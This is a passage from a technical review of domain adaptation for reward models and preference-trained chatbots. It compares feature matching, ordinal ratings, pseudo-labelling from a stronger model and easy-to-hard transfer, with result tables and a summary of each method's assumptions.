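For example, the preferred response might have a rating of 7 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, while the rejected one has a rating of 6 or 4 with equal probability. The preferred response then has the higher rating with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. In some pairs, each response is also labeled bad, normal or good. For these, training concentrates the probability on ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, respectively.

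The paper describes one of its experiments as semi-supervised domain adaptation. The target task was role play, with 31,000 quality-labelled examples. Adding the same number of general examples raised the overall score from 65.4 to 70.2, compared with a rise from 63.5 to 66.3 for an ordinary reward model. The general examples had preference labels but no quality labels, while the target was fully labelled, so this is the reverse of DIAL's problem.

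The overall score also includes three measures of whether the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a question are actually good or bad. On pairwise comparisons alone, the general data added 3.7 points to the new model and 3.4 to the ordinary one. The extra preferences therefore improved both models' ranking by about the same amount, and the rating scale mainly helped to identify the best and worst responses. This is still useful for best-of-$n$ selection, provided that "good" means the same in role play as elsewhere.

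### Pseudo-labels from a stronger model

Karouzos and colleagues trained chatbots, not just reward models. Their large gain from pseudo-labelling on news summaries was discussed earlier with DIAL. They also tested transfer from engineering questions to cooking questions on Reddit, and from cybercrime to violence in safety training. They compared five ways of learning from preferences, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

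The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's response in the target domain to the reference response. Llama first learned from example responses, and in the DPO columns it then learned from preferences. These preferences came from the source domain in the first three rows and from pseudo-labels in the last row.

| Example responses | News, examples only | News, then DPO | Cooking, examples only | Cooking, then DPO |
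|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 36.1% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 61.5% |
| Source and target | 57.3% | 68.5% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Target | 54.9% | 56.8% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Pseudo-labelled target | 83.4% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Target examples without preferences help a great deal on news, probably because the chatbot has to learn a new style of writing. On cooking, the same examples add at most 5 points. A reward model only has to rank responses, which may be why the target text loss had so little effect in DIAL's experiments.

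Pseudo-labels add about 15 points on cooking, but it's doubtful that this measures transfer. Before any adaptation, Llama did about as well on cooking questions as on engineering questions, so there was little difference to reduce. After DPO on pseudo-labelled cooking answers, it also won 72.8% of comparisons on engineering questions, compared with 59% to 64% for the other DPO models. The stronger teacher seems to have made it better at answering questions generally. The researchers checked for this on news by pseudo-labelling the source as well, but they don't report the same check for cooking.

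The size of this small gap depends on the judge's instructions. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers that treat cooking like engineering, the score of the chatbot trained only on engineering preferences fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the pseudo-labelled one rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. One answer from the engineering-trained chatbot explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey mainly as protection against smoke and oven fires. That answer counts as helpful under general criteria, though a cook might have wanted information about gravy. A general test of helpfulness can therefore miss differences between two forums' standards.

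In the safety test, a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model for cybercrime gave safe responses to 43.9% of cybercrime prompts and 39.5% of prompts about violence. With pseudo-labelled violence data, the figures were 99.8% and 95.6%. But the first reward model failed on its own domain too, so the difference isn't mainly due to transfer. The score is also just the share of responses that a filter doesn't flag, so a chatbot that refused every request would get 100%.

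How much variety the news summaries lost depended on how the chatbot learned from the pseudo-labels. Training directly on the pairs brought the measure of differences in meaning below 0.1, while reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the pseudo-labels kept it at 0.22 to 0.25. There was little loss of quality, as the better of the two reinforcement learning methods still won 80.2% of comparisons on news.

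These results are weaker evidence of how accurately such a reward model ranks responses. Every pseudo-labelled pair places the stronger model's response above the one in the original dataset. A reward model can rank all these pairs correctly by recognising the stronger model's style, but it would then be of little use for choosing between two responses from the same chatbot. Having the stronger model compare responses of similar origin would suit DIAL's purpose better. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test this on reward models. None of their adaptation strategies matches distributions either, so the study can't show whether adding matching to pseudo-labels would help.

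### From easy problems to hard ones

Pseudo-labelling requires a teacher that is already good at the target task, and no such teacher exists for work that no available model or person can judge reliably. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead trained reward models on easy mathematics problems and used them on harder ones. The reward models helped to select better solutions to the hard problems and to improve the solver through reinforcement learning, although human supervision covered only the easy problems.

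Mathematics suits this approach because correctness is the standard at every level, and the steps of a long solution resemble those of a short one. Suppose a reward model accepts a correct step 98% of the time and a wrong step 10% of the time, and accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. It would then accept 90% of correct solutions with 5 steps, but only 55% of those with 30. A developer who used a fixed threshold would conclude that the model fails on hard problems.

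Solution length has less effect on comparisons between solutions. A solution with one wrong step passes 9.2% of the time if it has 5 steps and 5.6% if it has 30. In both cases a correct solution is 9.8 times as likely to pass as a flawed one of the same length. The reward model can therefore still choose well among solutions to one hard problem, as long as its accuracy on single steps doesn't fall.

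Essays don't divide in this way, because every paragraph can be clear and well supported while the essay as a whole repeats itself or never answers the question. To transfer from fragments to essays, a reward model would need some source of information about the whole, such as a few graded essays or a language model that can already distinguish well-organised essays from poorly organised ones.

### What each method needs

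The table summarises the methods. Their gains come from different tests and measures, so the figures don't rank them.

| Method | Needs besides source preferences | Main assumption | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching (DIAL) | Unlabelled target responses | Matching brings together responses of equal quality | On essays, 0.05 in Spearman's correlation over the source-only model, but none over a source text loss |
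| Representation anchoring (ANCHOR) | Frozen copy of the pretrained model | Pretrained features already suit the target | 0.9 points of accuracy on average over 24 transfers |
| Text-prediction loss | Nothing | Pretrained features already suit the target | 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs; between −3.7 and +3.7 in a later test |
| Pretraining on response pairs | Unlabelled responses, and target labels in the summary test | Learning to write responses helps a model compare them | 10.9 points on summaries without unlabelled target text, 18.2 with it |
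| Ordinal ratings | Target preferences and quality labels | "Good" means the same in both tasks | 4.8 points overall from adding general data, against 2.8 for an ordinary reward model |
| Pseudo-labelling | Target prompts with reference responses, and a stronger model | The stronger model's responses are better by the target's standards | 47 points in win rate on news and 16 on cooking, when training on examples only |
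| Easy-to-hard transfer | Candidate solutions to hard problems | The standard and the kinds of steps stay the same | Better solutions to hard mathematics problems |
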